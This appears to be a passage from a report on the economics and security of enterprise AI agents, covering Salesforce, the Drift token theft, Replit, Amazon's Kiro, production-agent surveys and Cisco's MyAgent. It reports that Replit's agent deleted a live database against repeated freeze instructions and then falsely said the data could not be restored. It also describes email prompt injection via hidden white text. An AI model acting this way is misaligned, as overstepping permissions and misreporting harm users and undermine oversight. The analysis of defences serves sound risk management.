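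The number of tasks is no better as a measure of the customer's return. Suppose two shops each have an agent that resolves 600 requests. One agent needs three tasks per request, and the other, which is badly set up, needs 12. The second shop gets the same benefit but adds 7,200 tasks to Salesforce's total instead of 1,800. If it pays by the action, its bill is also four times as large.

Milano said the platform with the inactive merchants had used 45 million units since starting about six months earlier, but that count of tasks doesn't show how many merchants began to sell. At 1,500 interactions a day, the total would come to about 165 units for each interaction. Perhaps the agent examines many merchants before it contacts one, or the company has other agents that Milano didn't mention.

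### The case for bundling

Salesforce has not explained in detail why it dropped the revenue figure, according to Faisal, but bundling is a plausible reason. If an ordinary licence costs $150 a month and a bundle with agents, data tools and Slack costs $250, Salesforce could attribute any part of the extra $100 to agents. Its reported agent revenue would depend on that choice, even if customers paid the same amount. The faster the bundles sell, the more the choice affects the total.

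The company had already given a similar explanation for a broader change in its accounts. Earlier in 2026, Salesforce (2026) described Agentforce as "deeply embedded across every application" and merged its revenue into two categories. One of them, "Agentforce Apps", includes ordinary sales and service software as well as agents. Product names added to the confusion. Dina (2026) reports in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* that Salesforce added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products in October 2025 and removed it from some of the biggest less than a year later.

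But Salesforce was already selling bundles in August, when it still published the figure. It could also report revenue from credits and conversations alone, which bundles don't obscure. According to Faisal, the news site Semafor, which first noticed the omission, commented that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story. The number was still rising when Salesforce last published it, and bookings of AI products grew by 180% in the year to October, so there is little reason to think revenue fell. It may have grown more slowly than the number of tasks, as it had in the previous quarter.

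Salesforce's total revenue does not show whether Agentforce is increasing sales. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports that revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion in the quarter to October, but $470 million of that came from Informatica, which Salesforce did not yet own in the same quarter of 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew between 8% and 9%.

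### Salesforce's own support department

Salesforce uses Agentforce on its own help site. Robin Washington, the finance chief, said the agent there had handled more than 5 million conversations by August 2026 and resolved 64% of them without a person. She did not define "resolved". A customer with the same resolution rate who paid $2 a conversation would pay about $3.13 for each resolution.

In 2025 Benioff said on a podcast that Salesforce had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. The company then gave a milder account, saying that the agent had reduced the number of support cases, so Salesforce no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers and had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales. An employee who moves to sales is still on the payroll, so the move saves money only if Salesforce would otherwise have hired someone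 for the sales job.

It is hard to credit the agent with all 4,000 jobs, given how many conversations it has resolved. If it started when Agentforce went on general sale, it resolved an average of about 145,000 conversations a month until August 2026, or 36 for each of the 4,000 jobs. At 160 working hours a month, each conversation would have had to save more than four hours of work. Some technical problems take that long, but an agent tends to resolve the easier ones. The agent was probably also resolving fewer conversations than this average in 2025, when Benioff made his claim.

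Washington also said that Slackbot saves Salesforce's employees 8.1 million hours a year, but she didn't explain how Salesforce measured this. That many hours equals the work of about 4,000 full-time employees. In the quarter to July 2026, the company's operating expenses rose by 12% and its revenue by 11%. Acquisitions account for part of the increase in costs, and Salesforce was also planning to hire 1,200 more salespeople, so the saved hours may have helped it grow without making it cheaper to run.

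## Security failures and unwanted actions

An agent that files expense claims has to read an employee's mail and write to the finance system. Anyone who steals that access can do the same, and the agent's own mistakes can do as much damage as its permissions allow. A company can reduce the risk by giving the agent less access, but then the agent can do less work. In three incidents in 2025, the access that made an agent useful also determined how much harm followed.

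### Customer data stolen through Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its supplier, Salesloft, connected it to customers' other systems, such as their records in Salesforce. Each connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password, and Salesloft stored these tokens in Drift's systems.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, between March and June 2025 an attacker got into the account where Salesloft kept its code, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce records, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker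 News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacker manipulated the AI model. The same theft could have happened through any program that held tokens for hundreds of companies. But agents need access to other systems to do their work, so a company that adds agents usually adds credentials that someone could steal.

The internet services company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attacker entered its Salesforce records on 12 August, studied them over several days, and copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which prevented further theft, and Cloudflare learned of the attack on 23 August.

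Cloudflare's security, IT, product, legal and communications staff all worked on the response. They searched the stolen text for access keys that customers had pasted into support requests. They found and replaced 104 keys, and found no suspicious use of them. They also disconnected every outside program from Salesforce and began reconnecting them with new credentials. Cloudflare did not put a price on the work. Many of the other affected companies presumably had to do similar work.

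Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September and gradually restored its connections to other programs. It changed credentials, cut privileges to the minimum and improved its logs. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action over the personal information of more than 72,000 people. In March 2026 the company, by then merged with its rival Clari, announced it would gradually retire Drift, according to *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (Demand Gen Report, 2026). The company gave product strategy as the reason, so it is unclear whether the theft contributed.

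### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told it to stop making changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters.

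The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered it anyway, so the lasting loss was much smaller than it first appeared. But he had initially believed the agent, and a less persistent user might have given up. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced a message about having panicked. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause. It is clearer why the mistake did so much damage. The app used the same database for testing and live data, and the agent had permission to delete it. Lemkin's warnings were only text instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Without permission to delete live data, the agent could not have deleted it, whatever the model produced.

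Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. Replit would also make data easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr thought separating the databases solved the main problem but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a true freeze on changes.

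Restoring data has limits too. According to Replit's documentation, customers can restore a live database to a point in the past seven or 28 days, depending on what they pay. If nobody notices a deletion in that time, this method can't undo it. SaaStr evidently still thought agents were worth the risk, since in 2026 it described running its business with three people and more than 21 agents.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

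In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

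Amazon rejected this account and blamed "misconfigured access controls". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Both explanations can be true, since the access settings determined what Kiro could delete, and Kiro may still have chosen badly within them. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

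Amazon said the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It still began requiring peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Employees described an earlier interruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS.

Failures in Amazon's online shop in March 2026 were far more serious, although AI's part in them is disputed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and another 6.3 million on 5 March. Amazon responded with 90 days of extra approvals and paperwork for critical changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a series of incidents. But Amazon told Rogelberg that only one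 of the incidents it discussed at a meeting that month had involved AI, and that AI had not written the faulty code in any of them. The lost orders can't be attributed to agents, but they give an idea of how much a bad software change can cost a large company.

### How security changes the return

Security lowers the return on an agent because controls cost money, reviews delay the launch, narrower permissions reduce what the agent can do, and a failure occasionally causes a large loss.

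In an invented example, an agent brings a company $1.5 million a year and costs $1 million, a return of 50%. There is also a 2% chance each year that a theft or destructive mistake will cost $10 million. The expected cost is:

2% × $10 million = $200,000 a year

The company can buy controls for $100,000 a year that reduce the chance of a loss to 0.5%.

| | Yearly benefit | Running cost and controls | Expected loss | Return |
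|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the risk | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 | not counted | 50% |
| Counting the risk | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | 25% |
| With controls | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 | $50,000 | 30% |
| With controls that also cut the benefit by 10% | $1,350,000 | $1,100,000 | $50,000 | 17% |

The controls prevent $150,000 of expected losses for $100,000, so they are worth buying unless narrower permissions reduce the agent's benefit by more than $50,000. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss might accept a lower return for more safety.

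Delaying a launch can cost more than the security controls. If a security review delays the launch by six months and the company pays nothing in the meantime, it gives up $250,000 of net benefit, before allowing for the risk. If it is already paying the full running costs, it gives up $750,000.

The company's accounts would rarely show the risk. Without controls, it would report a 50% return in any year with no loss, and it has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. In a year with a loss, the return would be about minus 86%. The 2% annual chance of a loss is the hardest number to estimate. At 0.5%, the expected cost is $50,000, but at 5% it is $500,000, which cancels the agent's net benefit.

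### How often security delays agents

Surveys from 2026 suggest that security concerns delay many agent projects, but companies that sell products for controlling agents or data sponsored several of these surveys. Okta, which sells software for managing who and what can log in to a company's systems, commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, and 57% described the effort needed to secure agents as high.

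24x7 reports an even higher figure from Apono, which sells access controls. In Apono's survey, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps. A respondent whose company had only added one short review step would count towards the 98%.

AvePoint's *AI Report eBook 2026* (2026) puts the average delay to AI deployments at six months. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, attributes the delay to unprepared data as well as weak governance and control, so security explains only part of it. Williams (2026), in *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots*, reports on a survey of 919 senior leaders at large companies by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring systems. About half of the leaders' agent projects were still pilots or earlier trials, and they named security and governance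 among the obstacles. Some of those projects may have been at that stage because they were new.

Companies often go ahead with AI agents despite weak governance. Domino Data Lab, which sells a platform for running AI systems, surveyed 639 senior AI leaders. Carrier Management reports that 29% of their organisations were scaling agents without the governance to manage them, and another 12% were piloting them without it. Domino also found that organisations whose governance fully kept pace with their use of AI were 3.9 times as likely to have agents in "governed production" as those whose governance only partly did. This is partly true by definition, because "governed production" requires governance.

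McKinsey's surveys differ on what is holding AI agents back. *State of AI* reports that in a survey of about 500 organisations, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as a barrier to scaling agents, more than named any other barrier. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* reports that business leaders in another McKinsey survey pointed to change management and departments that work in isolation. People responsible for security may see it as the main obstacle, while everyone else may see it as one of many. The surveys measure concerns and delays, so they don't show how many projects companies cancelled because of security.

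### Controls and the evidence for them

Companies use several measures to limit what can go wrong:

| Measure | What it does | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Lets the company restrict or shut off the agent without locking out an employee | Someone has to manage the extra accounts |
| Least access | Keeps the agent, or a thief with its key, to what the task requires | The agent can't handle tasks that nobody foresaw |
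| Approval before irreversible actions | Gives a person the chance to stop a deletion or payment | Takes time, and people may approve without reading |
| Test copies of systems | Confines mistakes to copied data | Someone still has to move the finished work to the live system |
| Logs | Record what the agent did, or what a thief took | Mostly help after the damage |
| Rollback | Restores deleted or altered data | Cannot recall stolen data or a sent email |

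The best evidence that one of these defences works comes from Okta, which also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to reach the company's Salesforce records, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is a form of least access, since the token worked only from certain places. The attacker did get in at Cloudflare, which also had a Drift token stolen. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how the company escaped a similar attack that autumn through Gainsight, another program connected to Salesforce. This evidence comes from only one company, which has a commercial reason to publicise its defences.

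Okta says this protection took "significant effort", including routing all employees' connections through a company network, but gives no price for it. Many software suppliers don't offer the setting. CyberScoop reports that many companies go without it because the set-up is manual, often laborious, and needs help from every supplier involved.

Limiting access to what the tool needed might also have reduced Cloudflare's loss. A tool that lets website visitors contact a company probably doesn't need to read the text of every past support case, and Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside programs only the access they require. Software has to enforce these limits, since stating them is not enough. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, finds that agents often exceed their intended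 permissions in routine work.

After the theft, Cloudflare could disable Drift's access to Salesforce without affecting its own staff, because Drift had a separate user account. The attacker deleted the main record of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. An alert about the first login from an unfamiliar location would have left more than four days to react, compared with only three minutes for an alert about the export.

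There is less evidence that the repairs at Replit and Amazon work. Keeping an agent away from live data should prevent a repeat of Lemkin's accident, but neither company, in its announcement, compared the number of accidents before and after the changes or said what the changes cost.

### The time that approvals take

Approvals can use up much of the time an agent saves. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month and saves six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. If an employee needs four minutes to check and approve each task, the saving falls to about 33 hours.

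The company can avoid much of that loss if most of the tasks are easy to undo. If only 50 of the 1,000 involve an irreversible action, such as deleting records or sending money, approving those takes a little over three hours and leaves almost 97 hours. The company then has to identify the irreversible actions correctly and make sure the agent cannot carry them out without approval. An agent that needs approval at six in the evening may also sit idle until morning.

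Frequent requests for approval can also make people check less carefully. Someone who has approved 200 harmless changes in a row may not read the next one closely. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but this did not prevent the December interruption. One request that describes the whole plan and marks the deletions may protect a company better than dozens of small ones.

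Companies would spend some of the time that approvals take even without AI. If Amazon normally requires a second person to approve changes to live systems, the time its engineers saved by letting Kiro work without that approval came from skipping the review, and they could have saved it without Kiro. A fair estimate of the agent's benefit would therefore compare an engineer and an agent working under the same approval rules.

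## How firms design agents that stay in use

Companies accept approvals and other checks because an agent can go wrong at any step, and an unnoticed mistake may cost far more than the work is worth. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they deal with this risk. Most kept the agent's work short and had a person check it.

### What agents in use have in common

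Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in production and six in pilots. They also ran an online survey with 306 responses and analysed the 86 that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some results come from far fewer than 86 people.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% said it took fewer than five. The paper sometimes words the first limit as "fewer than 10". The 95% interval for the 68% is about 56% to 79%. These limits don't cap the length of the whole job, because the agent can continue once someone has approved the work so far.

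Developers in 16 of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the agent's steps in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It chooses how to do each step but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a closed test environment with strict automated checks.

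Fourteen of the 20 teams also kept the model simple, using it as the supplier delivered it and steering it with written instructions. Further training took a lot of work, and teams had to repeat it whenever they moved to a new version.

Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. For example, one agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers but has no permission to change anything. About half of the agents in the survey mainly served the company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

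Only 31 people answered the question about how they check an agent's work. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% used another AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the work. In two cases, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, and the team sent an expert the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

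Pan and colleagues did not compare the agents that reached users with failed projects, so their findings are weak evidence of why those agents succeeded. Many failed agents may also have had short runs and human checks. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and events at Berkeley, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. They also did not measure returns.

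Pan and colleagues revised their paper for a 2026 conference, but their data are from 2025, and the design of agents has changed since then. By October 2026, according to *Work Agents*, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code could work on a job for several days and take over some of the checking. A ten-step limit is probably out of date for much programming work, where automated tests find many errors within minutes. A limit makes more sense when errors take longer to appear. The team with the insurance agent, for example, learns of some mistakes only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is late.

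### Why long tasks fail more often

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at other steps. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. To reach 82% over fifty steps, the agent would have to get each step right 99.6% of the time, making a fifth as many mistakes.

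Checking an agent's work along the way saves a lot of rework. If a reviewer can recognise every mistake but checks only at the end of a fifty-step job, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 137 steps. If she checks after every ten steps and sends back only the faulty part, it needs about 61 steps. She checks about six times instead of about three, but reads less than half as much in total.

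In practice, however, errors are not independent, and an agent that misreads an instruction at the start may get everything after it wrong. But if an agent that is 98% reliable per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99% per step, and its success rate over fifty steps rises from 36% to 61%.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on 90% of tasks but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the other 10%. It still gets 98% of steps right on average, but it completes about 91% of ten-step tasks and 90% of fifty-step ones. A company in this position would gain much more from keeping the difficult tasks away from the agent than from shortening every task.

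### The cost of checking and of missed errors

Suppose a person does a task for $20. An agent costs $1, checking its work costs $5, and having a person redo a failed task costs $20. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the check finds every failure, the average cost is:

$1 + $5 + 20% × $20 = $10

The company saves half the cost of the task. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures, or 2% of all tasks, go unnoticed and cost $500 each, for example because the company pays the wrong supplier. The average cost becomes:

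$1 + $5 + 18% × $20 + 2% × $500 = $19.60

The saving has almost vanished, although the agent is as good as before. The table gives the average cost at other success rates:

| Agent's success rate | Check finds every failure | Check misses a tenth of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | $18.80 | $49.52 |
| 80% | $10.00 | $19.60 |
| 90% | $8.00 | $12.80 |
| 98% | $6.40 | $7.36 |

If the check finds every failure, the agent saves money as long as it succeeds more than 30% of the time. If the check misses a tenth of the failures, the agent has to succeed more than 79% of the time. A company whose check misses a tenth could pay for a better one. At 80% success, missing only a twentieth would lower the average cost to $14.80, so the company could spend up to $4.80 more on each check. Dropping the check to save $5 would raise the average cost to $101, because every failure would go unnoticed.

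People make expensive mistakes too. If employees doing the same task make an unnoticed $500 error 1% of the time, the task costs an average of $25 without the agent, and the agent saves $5.40 instead of $0.40. Many companies can't make this comparison. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work.

### Choosing narrow tasks

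An average success rate can hide the fact that an agent saves money on some tasks and loses it on others. Suppose a company has 10,000 of these tasks a year. The agent succeeds on 90% of the 6,000 routine ones and 65% of the 4,000 unusual ones, or 80% overall. If the check misses a tenth of the failures, using the agent costs an average of $12.80 for a routine task and $29.80 for an unusual one. The company saves $4,000 a year if it gives the agent every task, but $43,200 if it gives the agent only the routine ones.

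To get that larger saving, the company has to recognise unusual tasks before the agent starts on them. It also has to spread the cost of setting up the agent over fewer tasks. If connecting and maintaining the agent costs $50,000 a year, even the 6,000 well-chosen tasks lose money. An agent built for a narrow task therefore saves money only if the task is frequent or is expensive for people to do.

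The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often chose the second kind. They considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the pay of the medical staff or senior engineers whose time it saved. They also favoured work that could wait. In the survey, 66% of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, in some cases overnight. Slower work leaves time to check an agent's output, which isn't possible with a voice agent because it has to reply immediately.

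When a task ends also matters. *Work Agents* distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from work that stays open while other people respond or circumstances change. An address correction is usually finished once the agent makes it, but managing a supplier's late deliveries for a month stays open throughout. In open-ended work, the agent has to track what remains to be done, and a reviewer has no single result to check.

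An agent can perform poorly even when its task is narrow. Alibaba's customer service agent handled only standard problems, but customers rated those chats lower than chats that staff handled alone.

### Testing on the company's own cases

A company can test an agent on past cases before giving it live work, once experts have agreed on the right result for each case. The test shows how often the agent will succeed with the company's own documents, customers and exceptions, which a supplier's test results cannot show. Uber, for example, used its past code changes to choose a cheaper setup for its code-review agent.

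Only five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built such a test set. Four of them used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and one started from scratch with answers from experts. Teams in specialised fields sometimes needed months to collect and label the cases. The other 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring the agent in use, and comparing two versions with live users. A company can evidently put an agent into use without a test set, but it may then learn about errors from its customers.

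A small test can easily mislead. If an agent succeeds on 45 of 50 cases, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. In the $20 task example, with a tenth of failures unnoticed, that means the firm could save anywhere from nothing to about $11 a task. Rare, expensive errors are even harder to measure. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At $500 each, mistakes at that rate would add $5 to the average cost of a task.

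The test should also check what the agent changed, not just what it reported at the end, because its report can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that nobody could restore his data. *Work Agents* describes a public test in which the agent has to send a text message from a phone, and the task counts as complete only if the phone's database contains the right message. A company could similarly check in its finance system that the agent entered the correct amount.

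Companies need to repeat the tests when they change models, because instructions that suit one model may not suit the next. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept an old model running alongside the new one because the upgrade would have broken its agent. A better model can also make old instructions unnecessary. In *How Cisco Secures Personal AI Assistants for 90,000 Employees* (Bronsdon, 2026), DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software business, described an agent that loaded a long list of security checks every time it reviewed a code change. Newer models already made those checks, so the list wasted tokens and drew the model's attention away from large changes.

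### Redesigning the whole workflow

McKinsey's 2026 survey is the most prominent evidence for changing the whole process around an agent. Tinkoff and colleagues call the 92 respondents who reported the largest gains, at least 5% of EBIT, "high performers". Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. A year earlier, the share among high performers was 55%.

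Redesigning a process around an agent could save more time than automating one step. Suppose a company handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month. A clerk spends ten minutes entering each one, and two colleagues spend another ten minutes between them checking and approving it, for a total of 333 hours. An agent that takes over only the data entry saves half of this time. If the company also decides that people need to check only the 200 invoices that don't match an order and a delivery, the work falls to about 33 hours.

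But the company could have introduced the matching rule without an agent. If it had, the clerk's data entry and the 200 checks would have taken 200 hours, so the agent accounts for 167 of the 300 hours saved. Crediting the agent with all 300 hours would nearly double its apparent benefit. The new process also lets 800 invoices through without a human check, so the company has to count any errors among them as a cost.

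McKinsey's comparison cannot isolate the effect of the redesign, because high performers also differed from other respondents in other ways. They were more than twice as likely to say their organisation spends over 15% of its technology budget on AI, and twice as likely to report that senior leaders were committed to AI. They also more often used AI to pursue growth or innovation, and had expanded their use of agents much further. Any of these differences could have contributed to their higher profits.

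The profits may also have come first. A company that earns money from an early AI project can afford to reorganise its departments, and its managers can more easily persuade staff to go along. In addition, the same person answered both questions, and someone who believes AI has transformed the company may be more inclined to call a modest change a fundamental redesign and to credit AI with a larger share of profit.

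High performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring what AI contributes, which makes the comparison less reliable. A company without such a process might earn just as much from AI but fall into the comparison group because it couldn't attribute 5% of its profit to AI.

Even if redesigning workflows does help, it seems far from sufficient. McKinsey's percentages, applied to its sample, imply that roughly 424 respondents came from organisations that had redesigned workflows. Only about 67 of them, or one in six, were high performers, compared with about one in 40 of those whose organisations had not.

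Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that a company's organisation can reduce or even cancel its gains from AI. They propose multiplying the AI expertise available to the company by two factors between zero and one: how well its hierarchy lets experts and users work together, and how well its incentives encourage appropriate use. If both are 0.7, the company can use only 49% of its expertise. Managers who set goals for AI specialists without considering the people who do the work would lower the first factor. The formula illustrates how organisational problems can compound, but Cho and colleagues base it on earlier research and argument and haven't measured either factor in companies.

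The agents described in Pan and colleagues' interviews mostly followed existing business processes. A company can therefore get an agent into regular use without fundamentally redesigning its processes, though it may earn less from the agent than it would with a redesign. A firm with many branches could measure the difference by giving the agent to all of them and introducing a redesigned process in a random half.

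### Engineers from the supplier

Some AI suppliers send their own engineers, often called forward-deployed engineers, to work inside a customer's business. They connect the agent to the customer's systems, watch how employees do the work, and adjust the agent until it handles the usual exceptions. For instance, an employee might mention an unwritten rule that one large client always receives its invoices late.

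In five of the 20 interviews by Pan and colleagues, problems with connecting an agent to older systems, and with those systems' security and compliance rules, had restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it. One team tuned its agent by hand for each client, using the client's feedback.

Evidence that embedded engineers improve the return is much weaker. NANDA reported that projects with an outside partner were about twice as likely to reach deployment, but this finding is doubtful and covers all kinds of partner, not just those that embed engineers. Companies that hire outside engineers may have larger budgets or more determined managers, which could explain any better results.

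Whether the engineers are worth their fee depends heavily on how many tasks the agent handles. Suppose two of them cost the customer $300,000 for six months and raise an agent's success rate on the $20 task from 80% to 90%. If a tenth of failures go unnoticed, that lowers the average cost per task by $6.80, so the customer needs about 44,000 tasks to recover the fee. A company with 100,000 tasks a year would recover it in a little over five months, but one with 10,000 would need more than four years, and would probably have replaced the agent by then.

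The supplier's engineers also have little reason to recommend a competitor's model or a simpler program that needs no AI. If the supplier provides the engineers for free, it presumably expects to recover the cost from later use. When they leave, the customer has to maintain the agent whenever the model changes. The customer can reduce these risks by having its own staff work alongside the engineers and by keeping the test cases and instructions.

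Some companies are already relying less on outsiders. Lieven Van der Veken of McKinsey says in the survey report that many leaders used to think they needed the right partner to move quickly, but now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves. In the survey, 32% of respondents, and nearly half of high performers, said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents. This suggests that in-house skills are becoming more useful, though it isn't evidence against embedded engineers, who can help a company build its own software.

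### Cisco's MyAgent

The network equipment maker Cisco is trying something much broader than the narrow agents that Pan and colleagues studied. Estrada (2026), in *Cisco is rolling out AI agents*, reported in July that the company would give each of its roughly 90,000 employees a personal agent, MyAgent, from the start of its financial year at the end of that month. MyAgent answers questions and carries out tasks. The finance chief, Mark Patterson, uses his mainly to compare Cisco's results with those of its competitors.

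Cisco built much of the system on its own servers. The software picks a suitable model for each request to limit token costs, as Uber is learning to do. Cisco told Estrada that it does not disclose the cost separately, so outsiders can't calculate a return.

Sampath told Bronsdon that before the launch, Cisco's IT department required that everything going into and out of the agents be secured, that each agent run in its own closed environment, and that employees' agents be kept separate from one another. It also required scans of the tools that agents use and the instruction files that employees add. These controls matter because most people connect their agent to their email first, and an attacker can hide instructions in white text at the bottom of a message, where the agent will read them but the employee won't see them.

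Limits of this kind apply to any task, so they suit an agent whose work nobody has defined in advance. But Cisco can't test MyAgent on a fixed set of cases as thoroughly as a company can test an agent that only processes invoices, so employees have to judge for themselves which tasks it does well. Cisco is offering them training and encouraging them to share what they learn, and its executives admitted that adoption on this scale is painful, according to Business Today's *Cisco to roll out AI agents to all 90,000 employees from August* (2026).

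Most of Cisco's published figures concern Circuit, an internal AI platform that employees were using before MyAgent arrived. Tarre (2026), in *Cisco outlines enterprise approach to scaling AI adoption*, reports that Cisco claims more than 100,000 users and 90% adoption among employees. Cisco's *Signals in the Noise*, an undated page of statistics, gives an average of more than 68,000 active users a month, a third of whom used Circuit every day.

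| Cisco's figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90,000 personal agents | How many agents Cisco counts for its employees | How many employees use them, and for what |
| 90% adoption of Circuit | Employees who have taken it up | How often they use it |
| 68,000 monthly users of Circuit | People who used it in an average month | The date, and whether contractors count |
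| Five or six hours saved a week | An average per employee | How Cisco measured it, and what happened to the time |
| "73% greater productivity" | Unclear | A definition |

If all 68,000 monthly users were employees, they would make up about 76% of the workforce, and the daily users about 25%. That is substantial use for an office tool, and Cisco says it reached that level without mandates or usage targets. The difference between 90% and 25% shows how much the definition of a user matters, as it did in the British trial of Copilot.

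The productivity claims are harder to accept. According to Tarre, Cisco says that AI coding tools save its software engineers an average of six hours a week and that other employees save five. British civil servants who kept diaries reported saving about two hours a week with Copilot. If Cisco's 90,000 employees each saved five hours a week, that would equal the work of more than 11,000 full-time employees. Cisco says its employees spend less time searching for information and more time making decisions and solving problems, which may be valuable but doesn't free up any cash.

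The 73% productivity gain in the headline of a Cisco case study doesn't fit the company's other numbers. An employee who saves five hours in a 40-hour week can produce about 14% more, close to the 15% that Cisco elsewhere reports for its engineers. A 73% gain would mean finishing a week's work in about 23 hours. The figure may be the share of employees who said they had become more productive, which would be a much weaker result.

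Cisco also has a commercial interest in its own agents' success, because it sells products for running and securing them. But its president, Jeetu Patel, said in *Businesses Need To Be Able To 'Delegate Fearlessly' To AI Agents* (Narcisi, 2026) that AI still has to become more trustworthy and economical for customers.

MyAgent has been in use for only about four months, so it is too early to know whether employees will keep using it. Cisco could still measure its effect by offering extra training to a random group of employees and seeing whether greater use leads to better results.

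## The search for gains in payroll and firm data

If AI makes many companies more productive, the effect should eventually appear in sales per employee, payrolls or job advertisements. Economists have looked for it in all three. Their data cover far more companies than any case study or trial, but they mostly record AI use in general, and some end before agents became common.

### Danish payrolls after two years of chatbots

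*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of workers to Denmark's monthly records of pay and hours. The main survey, from late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, software development, clerical work and teaching.

The researchers compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for chatbot users and for similar non-users in the same occupation. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Looking at changes matters because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Economists once found a similar gap for people who used computers at work, but two critics cast doubt on computers as the cause by showing that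 people who used pencils also earned more.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that by December 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours for users or workplaces. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Their method can detect changes, since they used it to find that users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users.

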